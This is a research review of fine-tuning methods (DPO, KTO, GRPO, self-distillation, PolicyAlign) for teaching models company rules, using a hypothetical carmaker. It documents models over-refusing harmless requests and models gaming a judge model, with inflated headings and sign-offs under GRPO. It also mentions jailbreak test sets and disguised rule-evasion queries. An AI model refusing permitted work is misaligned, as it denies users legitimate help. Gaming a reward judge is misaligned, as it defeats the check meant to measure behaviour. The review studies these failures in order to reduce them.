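Two studies of distillation, in which one model learns from another's word probabilities, also support including a model's own text in training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model became safer when a safety-trained teacher guided it through its own text instead of the teacher's. The teacher was the same in both cases, so better labels can't explain the difference. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), when self-generated examples were left out of the teacher's training, safety stayed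 about the same but scores fell on nearly all tests of general ability.

Answers borrowed from another model can also affect how the trained model sounds. In the summarising experiment of Karouzos and colleagues, models that had learned from a teacher picked up its habit of writing that "the article discusses" one thing and "the author argues" another. This pattern appeared in about 10% of their summaries, close to the teacher's rate, compared with 0.2% for models trained on human preferences. The LLM judge did not penalise it, but AutoVia's customers might notice if every reply followed the same pattern.

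### Contrast within a pair

A pair can teach a model nothing about the rule even when both answers come from the right source. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. They trained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, starting from versions that could not yet follow instructions. At many points during training, GPT-4o classified the models' answers to 550 questions as supportive, neutral or opposed.

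SFT changed these positions quickly. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Preference training on two popular datasets then had less effect. DPO changed the probability of any position by at most 0.13 on the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues list figures. SimPO, a similar method that uses no reference model, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, so their description of the effect of preference training as minimal is too strong for that method.

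The explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in length, tone or style. The researchers therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Llama-3-3B's support on immigration rose by 0.53 when DPO favoured the supportive answers. With the labels reversed, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, which had been rare in its answers after SFT. A company could see the same partial result if its rule calls for answers the model rarely gives.

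The experiment also makes β harder to choose. In the derivation of DPO, a smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values kept their models closer to it. Because the two conflict, a team should test several values on its own data.

Training models on their own answers reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment but produced the safest models in *More is Less*. Contrast may also explain this difference. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs consisted of two refusals, so they contained no example of the behaviour that training was meant to discourage.

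If most of the change in behavior comes from SFT, a company should put its rules into the SFT examples as well as the DPO pairs. Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in much larger models in an informal 2026 research update. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only SFT scored much like the released versions on unsafe answers and over-refusal. The team did not want to extend this conclusion to other model families.

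### Allowed questions that look forbidden

A dataset about rules tends to contain many refusals, which can make the model over-cautious. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on LLaMA-7B, which had no safety training, using 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which were refusals. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples made the model much less harmful without lowering its general ability. With 2,000, it gave over-cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

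At that point safety examples made up only 9% of the data, so their share alone seems an unlikely cause. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A model could reduce its loss by refusing any prompt that contained a word like "shoot" or "kill", because few examples showed that this was wrong.

Later work supports this explanation. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that identifies the features of harmful training prompts that a model learns to associate with refusal, then generates harmless prompts with the same features. Including 248 such prompts in the training data gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than including about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, which still left strong over-refusal. This makes it a little less likely that Alpaca alone explains SpecAlign's lower refusal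 scores, although the training set-ups differ.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a design closer to a company's rule. It pairs questions about the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. The model therefore can't use the subject alone to decide which question to refuse. Adding these pairs sharply reduced needless refusals near the boundary, while refusals of the forbidden requests stayed high. Verifying the pairs brought no significant further improvement.

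AutoVia could write its own version:

- **Forbidden:** "Which is safer for two small children, your Vertex or the Corvane Trail?"
- **Allowed:** "Which is safer for two small children, your Vertex or your Summit?"

Each question would then need its own answer pair, with a needless refusal as the rejected answer to the allowed one.

The model can often supply the helpful answers itself. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each harmless but suspicious-looking prompt and keeping one that isn't a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and this method found a usable answer for 91% of the prompts. The model refused the other 9% all four times, and these are probably the prompts where it most needs training. A company should get answers to them from a person or another model rather than discard them.

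*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that stock refusal statements, such as "I can't help with that", cause needless refusals. Training only on the reasons that follow these statements reduced needless refusals with little loss of safety. AutoVia's compliant answer about the Trail begins with "I can't compare our cars", which may be a poor opening to repeat across hundreds of examples. The answer could instead say "The Vertex has a five-star overall crash rating, and NHTSA publishes ratings for other makers' cars", which follows the same rule without that phrase.

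Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues appear to give the opposite advice, recommending keeping safe data out of safety training. When they replaced or supplemented Egida's pairs with general preference data, models always ended up less safe. But they tested these mixtures only for unsafe answers, not for over-refusal, and the added data were not designed to resemble forbidden requests. Their result is a reason to avoid padding a dataset with unrelated material, but it doesn't weaken the case for including allowed requests that resemble forbidden ones.

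Varying the form of the prompts also helps. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on harmful questions still often obeyed harmful instructions. AutoVia's data should therefore include requests such as "Make me a table of the Vertex and the Trail" as well as direct questions about which car is safer.

### DPO, KTO and other losses

Apparent differences between training methods can come from differences in data, as a study from GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, shows. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) as ways to stop an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters from producing toxic text in Singlish, a creole based on English.

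KTO does not need pairs, only individual answers labelled good or bad. The method calculates how much more likely an answer has become relative to the reference model, log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)], and subtracts a baseline that reflects how far the model has moved overall. Training pushes the result up for good answers and down for bad ones. KTO can therefore learn from a harmless question with one good answer, which DPO can't use without a rejected answer.

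In this study, toxic prompts had both a refusal written by GPT-4o and the model's own toxic answer, while harmless prompts had only a normal answer. DPO therefore used only the toxic prompts.

| Training | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO without harmless prompts | 99.3% | 30.6% |

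KTO looks far better than DPO when its training data includes harmless prompts, but without them it over-refuses even more than DPO. Most of the difference came from the data rather than the loss function. Lim and colleagues could have used the harmless prompts in DPO too, by adding a needless refusal as the rejected answer to each one, but they did not test this.

SFT alone achieved nearly all of the improvement. Adding DPO raised correct refusals by less than one percentage point, but it raised needless refusals by almost 23 points. A model trained with DPO without SFT first refused 69.4% of harmless prompts. A company with good SFT results should check whether adding DPO helps.

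DPO can also undo what a model learned in SFT. In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B gave safe answers to 96% of test prompts about violence after SFT, but to 63% after DPO on pairs from the same synthetic data. The rate stayed above 95% with KTO and with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. DPO caused no such drop in Llama-3.1-8B, so the problem depends on the model as well as the method.

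In other circumstances, DPO is the strongest option. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of SFT and two kinds of preference training for restoring safety to four models that had lost it. DPO restored safety best overall, but it made the models less useful. The loss of usefulness depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 often became much less useful, under some kinds of SFT as well as DPO, while Gemma 2 stayed fairly stable. Restoring lost safety training also requires a larger change than teaching a well-behaved model one new rule.

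None of these comparisons identifies a loss that a company should always choose. KTO is convenient when many questions have only one answer, for example in logs of conversations that staff have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. DPO suits a company that already has checked pairs, provided the pairs include permitted questions.

### How far the findings apply to company rules

| Finding | Study | Models tested | Relevance to company rules |
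|---|---|---|---|
| Most safety gains came within about 2,000 pairs | Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | 7 to 72 billion parameters, already aligned | Low for the number, because the models already refused many harms. A company can copy the method of testing several data sizes. |
| Examples from the target subject beat equally well-written examples from another | Karouzos and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion parameters | Moderate. The clearest result concerns summaries, but house rules may be just as specific. |
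| Pairs from a model's own answers gave the safest results | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion parameters | Moderate. A model could learn a writer's style under any rule, but differences in labelling exaggerate the effect. |
| Own answers help most once they beat the alternative | Sun and colleagues | 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Moderate. The study measured helpfulness, but the test is easy to repeat with compliance. |
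| Pairs with little contrast in values changed values less | Bhatia and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion parameters | High. A pair must differ on the rule to teach it. |
| Too many safety examples caused over-refusal | Bianchi and colleagues | 7 to 13 billion parameters, not aligned before | High for the risk, low for the threshold of 2,000 examples. |
| A few allowed look-alikes worked better than many general examples | *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* | Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models | High. House rules often separate very similar questions. |
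| Leaving out harmless prompts mattered more than choosing DPO or KTO | Lim and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | High. The starting point resembles a company's, although the rule concerns toxicity. |
| DPO restored lost safety best, at a cost in usefulness | Zhang, Li and colleagues | Four aligned models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | Low. Restoring old behaviour differs from teaching a new rule. |

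## Controlled comparisons: AI feedback and other methods against fixed pairs

Most of the experiments so far trained models on answer pairs that existed before training began. Those pairs don't change if the model picks up a bad habit partway through. RLAIF can correct for this because a judge scores the answers the model is writing at that point. PolicyAlign, a method from June 2026, also trains a model on its current answers, but replaces the judge with a copy of the model that has the policy in its prompt.

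### How training on AI feedback works

RLAIF repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The model gets a question, without the policy, and writes several answers.
2. A judge, usually another language model with the policy in its prompt, scores each answer.
3. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.
4. A penalty holds the model back if its probabilities move too far from those of the reference model.

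The penalty matters because a judge checks only for what its instructions mention. Without the penalty, a model could earn high scores by, for example, giving every customer the same approved sentence.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the form of reinforcement learning in most of the studies below, subtracts the average score for a question from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose AutoVia's model writes four answers to the parent's question about the Vertex and the Trail:

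| Answer | Judge's score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the Vertex's rating and declines the comparison | 1.0 | +1.6 |
| Declines to discuss safety at all | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gives the Vertex's rating and hints that the Trail did worse | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Says that the Vertex is safer | 0 | −1.1 |

The first answer becomes more likely and the last two less likely. The flat refusal got an average score, so this update barely changes its likelihood. Once the model writes four equally good answers, every relative score is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. DPO keeps widening the margin even on pairs that the model already gets right.

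DPO and methods like GRPO optimize the same objective but estimate it differently. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that methods like GRPO rely on noisy estimates from sampled answers. DPO compares two known answers without that noise.

### Cost, coverage and pleasing the judge

Fixed pairs require less judging and computing than RLAIF. Checking both answers in 2,000 pairs takes 4,000 verdicts, and it only has to be done once. If RLAIF samples eight answers to each of 2,000 questions and goes through the questions three times, the judge has to give 48,000 verdicts. The judge also needs its own hardware. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 16 processors for about 26 hours of reinforcement learning on models that read images and text, and half of the processors only computed rewards. Their SFT stage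 used 8 processors for 3 hours. A company can also reuse a file of pairs on its next model, and its lawyers can read the file before training starts.

RLAIF covers more of the model's actual mistakes than DPO. If AutoVia's model begins turning away customers who ask about the Vertex and the Summit, a judge that penalises needless refusals will give the first such answer a lower score. DPO can penalise that refusal only if someone put it into a pair beforehand. But RLAIF still depends on the choice of questions, because the judge can't score the refusal if the training set has no question about the Vertex and the Summit.

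The main risk is that the model learns to raise the judge's score instead of following the rule. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) used the same judges to pick the best and worst of eight answers for DPO and to score answers during GRPO. Before training, one count of headings in the model's answers was 17. With the paper's own two judges, it rose to 20 and 21 after DPO, but to 39 and 43 after GRPO. With a judge from earlier work, GRPO raised it to 117, and the count of closing remarks rose from 10 to 133. An AutoVia judge that overrates polite sign-offs could have a similar effect on the assistant.

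*CroCo* (2026) compared DPO on fixed pairs with DPO on freshly scored answers, using the same reward model for both. With fixed pairs, a 9-billion-parameter model improved its average result on Danish tasks by about 0.6. With fresh answers, it stayed within 0.2 of its starting point. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model exploits features that the reward model overvalues. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found the opposite on mathematics and general instruction-following, where DPO and GRPO on fresh answers performed alike and clearly beat DPO on fixed pairs. A program can check a mathematical answer exactly, so the model has less opportunity to raise its score without improving the answer. A rule such as AutoVia's ban on comparisons falls between these cases in how reliably it can be checked, because a judge can easily spot a rating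 for the Trail but may miss a hint.

### From Constitutional AI to reasoning over the rules

Anthropic introduced training on AI feedback for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company's earlier harmless assistants tended to give evasive answers, and it wanted a model that would explain its objections instead. The method used a short list of principles in place of human labels for harm.

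Training had two phases. In the first, the model answered a request, criticised its answer using the principles and rewrote it. SFT then trained it on the revised answers. In the second, the model wrote two answers to each request and an AI judge picked the better one. These choices were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic described the result as harmless but non-evasive. The critique step could also produce answer pairs for DPO, with the first draft as the rejected answer and the revision as the chosen one.

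Anthropic went on to use the method for its Claude models. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge too much discretion. They broke their policy into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities joins the ordinary reward:

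total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ is the probability that the first proposition is true and w₁ is its weight. The researchers had a model write good, mediocre and unacceptable answers to each request, then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked them correctly. People labelled only 518 answers, to tune the grader's instructions. For AutoVia, the propositions might include "states a rating or fault of a competitor's car" and "declines the whole request", both with negative weights.

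Mu and colleagues compared this with the older approach, in which human annotators rated answers to the same safety requests and a reward model learned from the ratings. Human evaluators who did not know which model had written each answer gave these results:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Allowed requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% |
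| Rule-Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules made the model a little less safe but avoided most of the over-refusal. The difference was smaller on the safe XSTest prompts, where the model trained with the rules answered 99.5% and the other model answered 95.5%. The comparison is weaker evidence about fixed pairs than it seems, because it changes both who gives the feedback and whether the feedback reaches the model directly or through a reward model. The models had also been trained only for helpfulness beforehand, so the comparison did not test a second alignment stage on finished models.

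The first model trained on the human data refused every allowed request in the evaluation. Only a third of the allowed requests in the data came with a badly rated refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by adding a low-ranked refusal to every allowed request, and the figures in the table come from the repaired version.

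A weak grader also causes over-refusal. The smallest grader judged 44% of propositions correctly and the largest 94%. With larger graders, the trained models made fewer needless refusals and stayed about as safe. Mu and colleagues caution that the method suits rules that are easy to state and check, and would be harder to apply to something like essay quality.

Scoring against a list of separate criteria, or rubric, has since become common. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that rubrics are used both as rewards during reinforcement learning and to build and filter pairs for DPO. A company can therefore use propositions without reinforcement learning.

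OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. First, a model with the relevant safety rules in its prompt generates examples of reasoning that refer to those rules, and a judge model removes the poor ones. SFT then trains the model on the remaining examples without the rules in the prompt, so that it learns to recall them. Reinforcement learning follows, using a judge model that is given the rules. A model trained this way on AutoVia's policy would note that the Trail is a competitor's car before deciding what to tell the parent.

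Open models soon had similar data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-1 as about 1,000 examples of reasoning guided by policies. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) moved the deliberation to the moment of answering, with the specification available to the model.

### PolicyAlign: a model with the rules teaches one without them

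New requirements are usually written down long before anyone has training examples for them. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model from the policy document alone, using two copies of the same instruction-tuned model. One copy, the teacher, has the policy in its prompt. The student gets only the user's request and is trained to behave more like the teacher, a method called self-distillation.

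GPT-5.4 first reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. Some of these are useless for training, because the model already handles them well or because they make little sense. A filter therefore keeps the requests on which the policy changes the model's behaviour most. For each request x, the student writes an answer u without the policy, and the teacher writes an answer t with it. The score is

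s(x) = (1/|u|) log p(u|x) − (1/|t|) log p(t|x)

Here p is the student's probability, and |u| and |t| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. Each term is an average log-probability per token, and the score is high when the student's average is much higher for its own answer than for the teacher's. For the question about the Trail, the averages might be −0.5 and −2.0, giving a score of 1.5. For a question about the size of the Vertex's boot, they might be −0.5 and −0.6, giving 0.1. Training would use the first question and drop the second.

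The score measures surprise rather than compliance, and no step checks that the teacher's answers follow the policy. A teacher that answered every question in stiff legal language would also produce high scores.

In the last stage, the student answers the remaining requests, and training compares the two copies' predictions at every token. The loss is the average, over the student's answers y, of

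Σᵢ KL[ p(·|x, y₍<i₎) ‖ q(·|x, K, y₍<i₎) ]

K is the policy text, q is the teacher's probability, y₍<i₎ is the part of the answer before token i, and the dot stands for every possible next token. This is the reverse KL divergence because the average uses the student's probabilities, whereas the forward version uses the teacher's.

The direction of the divergence matters because reverse KL heavily penalises the student for favouring words the teacher would avoid, but hardly penalises it for omitting words the teacher might use. Suppose that after "The Vertex is", the student gives the word "safer" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.01. That word adds 0.8 × log(80), or about 3.5, to the reverse divergence. If the teacher instead gives a word a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it only 0.01, the word adds almost nothing. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses the standard terms, calling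 reverse KL mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on the most likely behaviour, and forward KL mode-covering.

Self-distillation is closer to RLAIF than it looks. With a fixed teacher, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the RLAIF objective with β at 1 and the reward

r(x,y) = log[q(y|x,K) / q(y|x)]

An answer earns a high reward if adding the policy to the prompt makes that answer more likely. The reward comes from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to write a scoring scheme. However, training can mostly teach only the behavior that the policy already produces when it is in the prompt. Wu and colleagues loosen this limit by slowly moving the teacher's weights toward the student's, so the teacher improves during training.

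### PolicyAlign's results

The general safety policy came from a risk-management profile by NIST, the US standards agency. Wu and colleagues applied it to several models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Safe XSTest requests answered | Mathematics (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| SFT | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
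| GRPO with a policy judge | 7.5% | 82.0% | 52.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

The first column averages four tests. Two use plainly harmful requests, and every trained model gave unsafe answers to less than 1% of them. Nearly all the difference between the trained models therefore comes from the other two, which test jailbreaks (requests reworded to get around a refusal). PolicyAlign's lead over GRPO is half a percentage point, reported without a margin of error, and could easily be chance. Its lead on XSTest is larger, at 6.8 points, or 17 of the 250 safe prompts.

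Every method reduced the number of safe requests the model answered. The model trained with PolicyAlign answered 14 fewer of the 250 than the original did. Models trained with two other reinforcement-learning methods answered 84.0% and 84.8% of them. With other starting models, PolicyAlign lowered the share answered by between 2 and 7.2 percentage points.

Unlike IBM's experiment and SpecAlign, this one includes the original model with the policy in its prompt. Training clearly beat the prompt on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the 14-billion-parameter version, the prompt alone reduced unsafe answers to 7.5%, compared with 3.0% for PolicyAlign. A larger model may therefore gain less from training, though the prompt also worked fairly well on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which gave 8.2% unsafe answers.

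The student also refused fewer safe requests than the prompted model it learned from. This may be because a policy in the prompt affects every question, while training used only the requests the filter selected. The moving teacher may also have helped.

Much of PolicyAlign's advantage depends on the filter. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained for the same amount of time on randomly chosen requests, its rates of unsafe answers on the two jailbreak tests were 26% and 28%, compared with 12% and 16% with filtered requests. The SFT model in the main comparison had rates of 14% and 18%. Wu and colleagues don't say whether SFT and GRPO used the filtered requests. If they didn't, the differences in the table may come from how the requests were chosen as well as from the training method.

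Tests in medicine, law and finance used policies that are closer to an organisation's own rules. These were the American Medical Association's principles, the American Bar Association's model rules and the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals, each rewritten as instructions for an assistant. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. PolicyAlign lowered the average rating from 1.75 to 1.10 in medicine and from 3.94 to 2.08 in law. On two finance tests, it lowered the average from 4.29 to 2.21 and from 1.93 to 1.13.

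PolicyAlign did this without making the model much less useful. In finance, the share of safe requests the model answered fell from 99.9% to 99.3% with PolicyAlign and to 85.6% with SFT. In law, the model trained with PolicyAlign answered 98.5% of safe requests. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3% with PolicyAlign and to 46.0% with SFT.

However, these tests measure harm, not compliance with each rule. The bar association's rules cover reasonable fees and conflicts of interest, and a model could get a low harmfulness score without learning those rules. AutoVia's violating answer about the Trail would probably score 1, the best possible, because it harms nobody.

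### Self-distillation in other experiments

Wen and colleagues found that a very similar method can make a model's answers less helpful. They put a list of safety principles in the teacher's prompt and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text, with reverse KL. Safety improved, but in comparisons of helpfulness the trained model beat the original only 25% of the time. Its answers became shorter and more formulaic. When asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the methods and why experts condemn them, while the trained model started with a refusal and offered to talk about sanctuaries.

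According to Wen and colleagues, the principles in the prompt had already made the teacher brief and cautious. Reverse KL then made the problem worse, because it barely penalises a student for dropping content that the teacher only sometimes includes. PolicyAlign's evaluation could have missed such a change, because XSTest records whether a model answers and the capability tests check facts and mathematics. A duller answer would not lower the score on either.

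GRPO failed in a different way in the same study. It kept helpfulness at 51% in the direct comparisons, but on another test the model complied with only 52% of safe requests, down from 95%. With self-distillation, it complied with 97%. A company therefore needs to measure both refusals and the quality of the answers the model does give.

Wen and colleagues fixed the problem by first training the teacher on a mixture of the original model's answers and safer ones, with the principles in the prompt. The student trained from this teacher beat the original model in 78% of comparisons on safety and 81% on helpfulness. AutoVia could apply the same idea by reading a sample of the teacher's answers before training and correcting any that sound like legal notices.

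Other work supports PolicyAlign's ranking of the methods on over-refusal. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on several reasoning models. After GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B resisted 84% of harmful requests and refused 10% of the safe XSTest prompts. The figures were 88% and 28% after SFT on STAR-1, and 83% and 4% after plain self-distillation. The training data differed between methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

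Liu and colleagues also identified two weaknesses of self-distillation. The first is that the teacher has to continue whatever the student has written, and the longer an unsafe answer gets, the less often the teacher can bring it to a safe ending. If AutoVia's student has already written that the Trail did worse in the side-impact test, the teacher can't remove that claim. In one set of trials, training on the first 512 tokens of each answer worked better than training on the first 1,024. The second weakness is that much of the difference between teacher and student is a matter of style. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference, and over half of that difference came from tokens unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* trains only on tokens that mark a decision about safety, roughly 2% of the total. This made the models safer, but on one of the three models in the main comparison, it refused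 nearly three times as many safe requests as plain self-distillation did.

Fu and colleagues use two teacher prompts, one that encourages refusal on harmful requests and one that encourages help on harmless ones. They also suggest a quick check that a company could run before training, which is to count how often the prompt turns the model's unsafe answer into a safe one. Across prompts with rates from 9% to 78%, a higher rate always meant a safer student, without more over-refusal. If putting AutoVia's policy in the prompt seldom stops the model from comparing the Vertex with the Trail, AutoVia should improve the prompt before training.

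*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour can develop over successive rounds of self-distillation even when the training material is harmless. A company that distils each revision of its policy into the previous year's model should also keep testing the model on the old rules.

### The missing comparison with DPO

PolicyAlign's baselines do not include DPO on answer pairs. This is odd, because its filter already produces such pairs. For every request, the model in training writes one answer with the policy and another without it. DPO could use these as chosen and rejected answers once someone had checked that each pair differs on the rule.

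None of the 2025 and 2026 studies considered here compares DPO on fixed pairs with both RLAIF and self-distillation for one written policy and one finished model. SpecAlign comes closest. Wang and colleagues found that their mixture of SFT and DPO beat GRPO, but they left unclear how GRPO got its scores. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used the same judge instructions for DPO and GRPO, but it trained a safety classifier, which labels requests instead of answering them. Each method correctly classified some requests that the other got wrong. For example, the DPO versions wrongly flagged a request for a program to download YouTube videos, which GRPO allowed, while one DPO version correctly flagged a request for sexual content that GRPO let through.

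*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO with methods that alter a model's internal activations. DPO beat one of these methods, Flow, on Llama-3.1-8B when both learned from the same 5,406 pairs, and it caused less over-refusal. DPO on these filtered pairs also beat DPO on the larger set they came from. These results do not show how DPO compares with a live judge.

Self-distillation may do better than DPO on some rules. Fu and colleagues found that the difference between a safety-prompted teacher and the original model lay mostly in the first 10 tokens of an answer, where a model settles on helping or declining. Self-distillation corrects those tokens directly, while DPO scores each prepared answer as a whole. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Portuguese-language model refuse harmful requests with DPO, one of them using pairs from the model's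 own answers. All three failed, and the developers turned to SFT. Their explanation is that DPO's training measures track two particular texts, while the model's behaviour depends on the first word it generates when writing freely.

DPO's effect on over-refusal varies too much to guess reliably how it would have scored in PolicyAlign's table. A model trained with SafeDPO refused about an eighth of the safe XSTest prompts. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained with standard DPO to rank instructions by authority refused 99% of the unsafe prompts but complied with only 41% of the safe ones. The order of the data may also matter. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, a Llama model refused 28% of harmless prompts after DPO on a file labelled as mixing harmful and harmless examples,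 and 75% after DPO on a file labelled as putting the harmful ones first.

AutoVia could run the comparison itself. It would take one set of customer questions, including some about the Vertex and the Summit, and save the model's answers with and without the policy. One copy of the model would learn from these pairs through DPO, a second from a judge through GRPO, and a third from the prompted model through self-distillation. A fourth would keep the policy in its prompt. The final marks should come from people or from a judge that took no part in training, since otherwise the same judge would both train and grade the GRPO copy. PolicyAlign's training took about 10 processor-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, so at least the self-distilled copy would need little computing time.

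## Benchmark studies: measuring compliance and over-refusal

To compare trained copies of its model, AutoVia needs a test that catches both answering questions the policy forbids and refusing questions it allows. A model could pass a test for only one of these errors by always refusing or always answering. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether AI agents go ahead with an action at work or hold back, includes two such trivial strategies as a check. Always holding back is right in 47.2% of cases and always going ahead in 52.8%, although each strategy makes one of the two errors in every case where that error is possible. The real models wrongly held back 28.1% of the time and wrongly went ahead only 1.0%. COMPASS, the benchmark that supplied the AutoVia example, reports nearly the opposite pattern for company policies.

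### Four types of question

Choi and colleagues, from BMW, AIM Intelligence and several South Korean universities, published the COMPASS benchmark in January 2026. They invented eight organisations, including a bank, a healthcare provider and a city government, and listed what each organisation's assistant may and may not discuss. Language models then wrote and checked 5,920 queries of four types. The examples here use AutoVia's two rules.

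| Type | Example | Queries in COMPASS |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | "What is the Vertex's crash rating?" | 384 |
| Allowed edge | "Which has the better crash rating, your Vertex or your Summit?" | 2,177 |
| Denied | "Is your Vertex safer than the Corvane Trail?" | 516 |
| Denied edge | "What will I miss about my Trail if I switch to a Vertex?" | 2,843 |

A model creates an allowed edge query by rewriting a forbidden question so that it complies with the policy but still looks forbidden. In one healthcare example, the user describes a colleague who has collapsed clutching their chest. The message seems to call for a diagnosis, but the user only wants the emergency cardiac unit's phone number and the right entrance for the ambulance.

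To create denied edge queries, a model disguises forbidden requests using techniques such as analogies and hypothetical scenarios. Two-thirds of the disguised versions use a template that specifies 300 to 800 words, and the rest use one that specifies 100 to 200. They therefore resemble determined attempts to get around the rules more than typical customer messages.

### Results with the rules in the prompt

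In the main test, each assistant had its organisation's policy in the system prompt and no extra training. The table shows the percentage of queries handled correctly, averaged over the eight organisations.

| Model | Allowed | Allowed edge | Denied | Denied edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 92.4 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
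| Kimi K2 | 97.5 | 91.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 90.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.6 | 79.7 | 37.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.3 | 82.6 | 39.6 | 18.6 |

The models handled 97.5 to 99.8% of plain allowed queries correctly, but only 13 to 40% of plain denied ones. Llama did worst on allowed edge queries and second worst on denied edge queries, so its needless refusals did not come with better enforcement.

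Larger models did better on allowed queries, but size helped little on denied edge queries. Qwen2.5-72B handled only 0.9% of these correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the best score of the fifteen models tested, at 33%. Giving the assistants relevant company documents made no consistent difference.

Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting to reflect realistic deployment, so its 3.3% result is weak evidence of how well it would apply a policy if it had time to reason. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

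### Compliant answers that count as failures

The low scores on forbidden queries are due in large part to the scoring rule. COMPASS counts an allowed query as handled if the assistant gives a real answer that follows the policy. It counts a forbidden query as handled only if the assistant explicitly refuses and its reply also follows the policy.

Suppose the parent asks about the Trail and the assistant replies, "The Vertex has a five-star overall crash rating, and NHTSA publishes ratings for other makers' cars." This reply follows both of AutoVia's rules, but the judge might classify it as an answer instead of a refusal, which would give it a score of zero. In the system prompt they wrote for AutoVia, Choi and colleagues even tell the assistant to "politely redirect" customers who raise prohibited topics.

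An appendix shows how often this may have happened:

| Judge's verdict on the reply | Denied | Denied edge |
|---|---|---|
| Refused and followed the policy | 25.8% | 9.2% |
| Answered and followed the policy | 63.1% | 65.7% |
| Answered and broke the policy | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Refused but still broke the policy | 0.7% | 0.6% |

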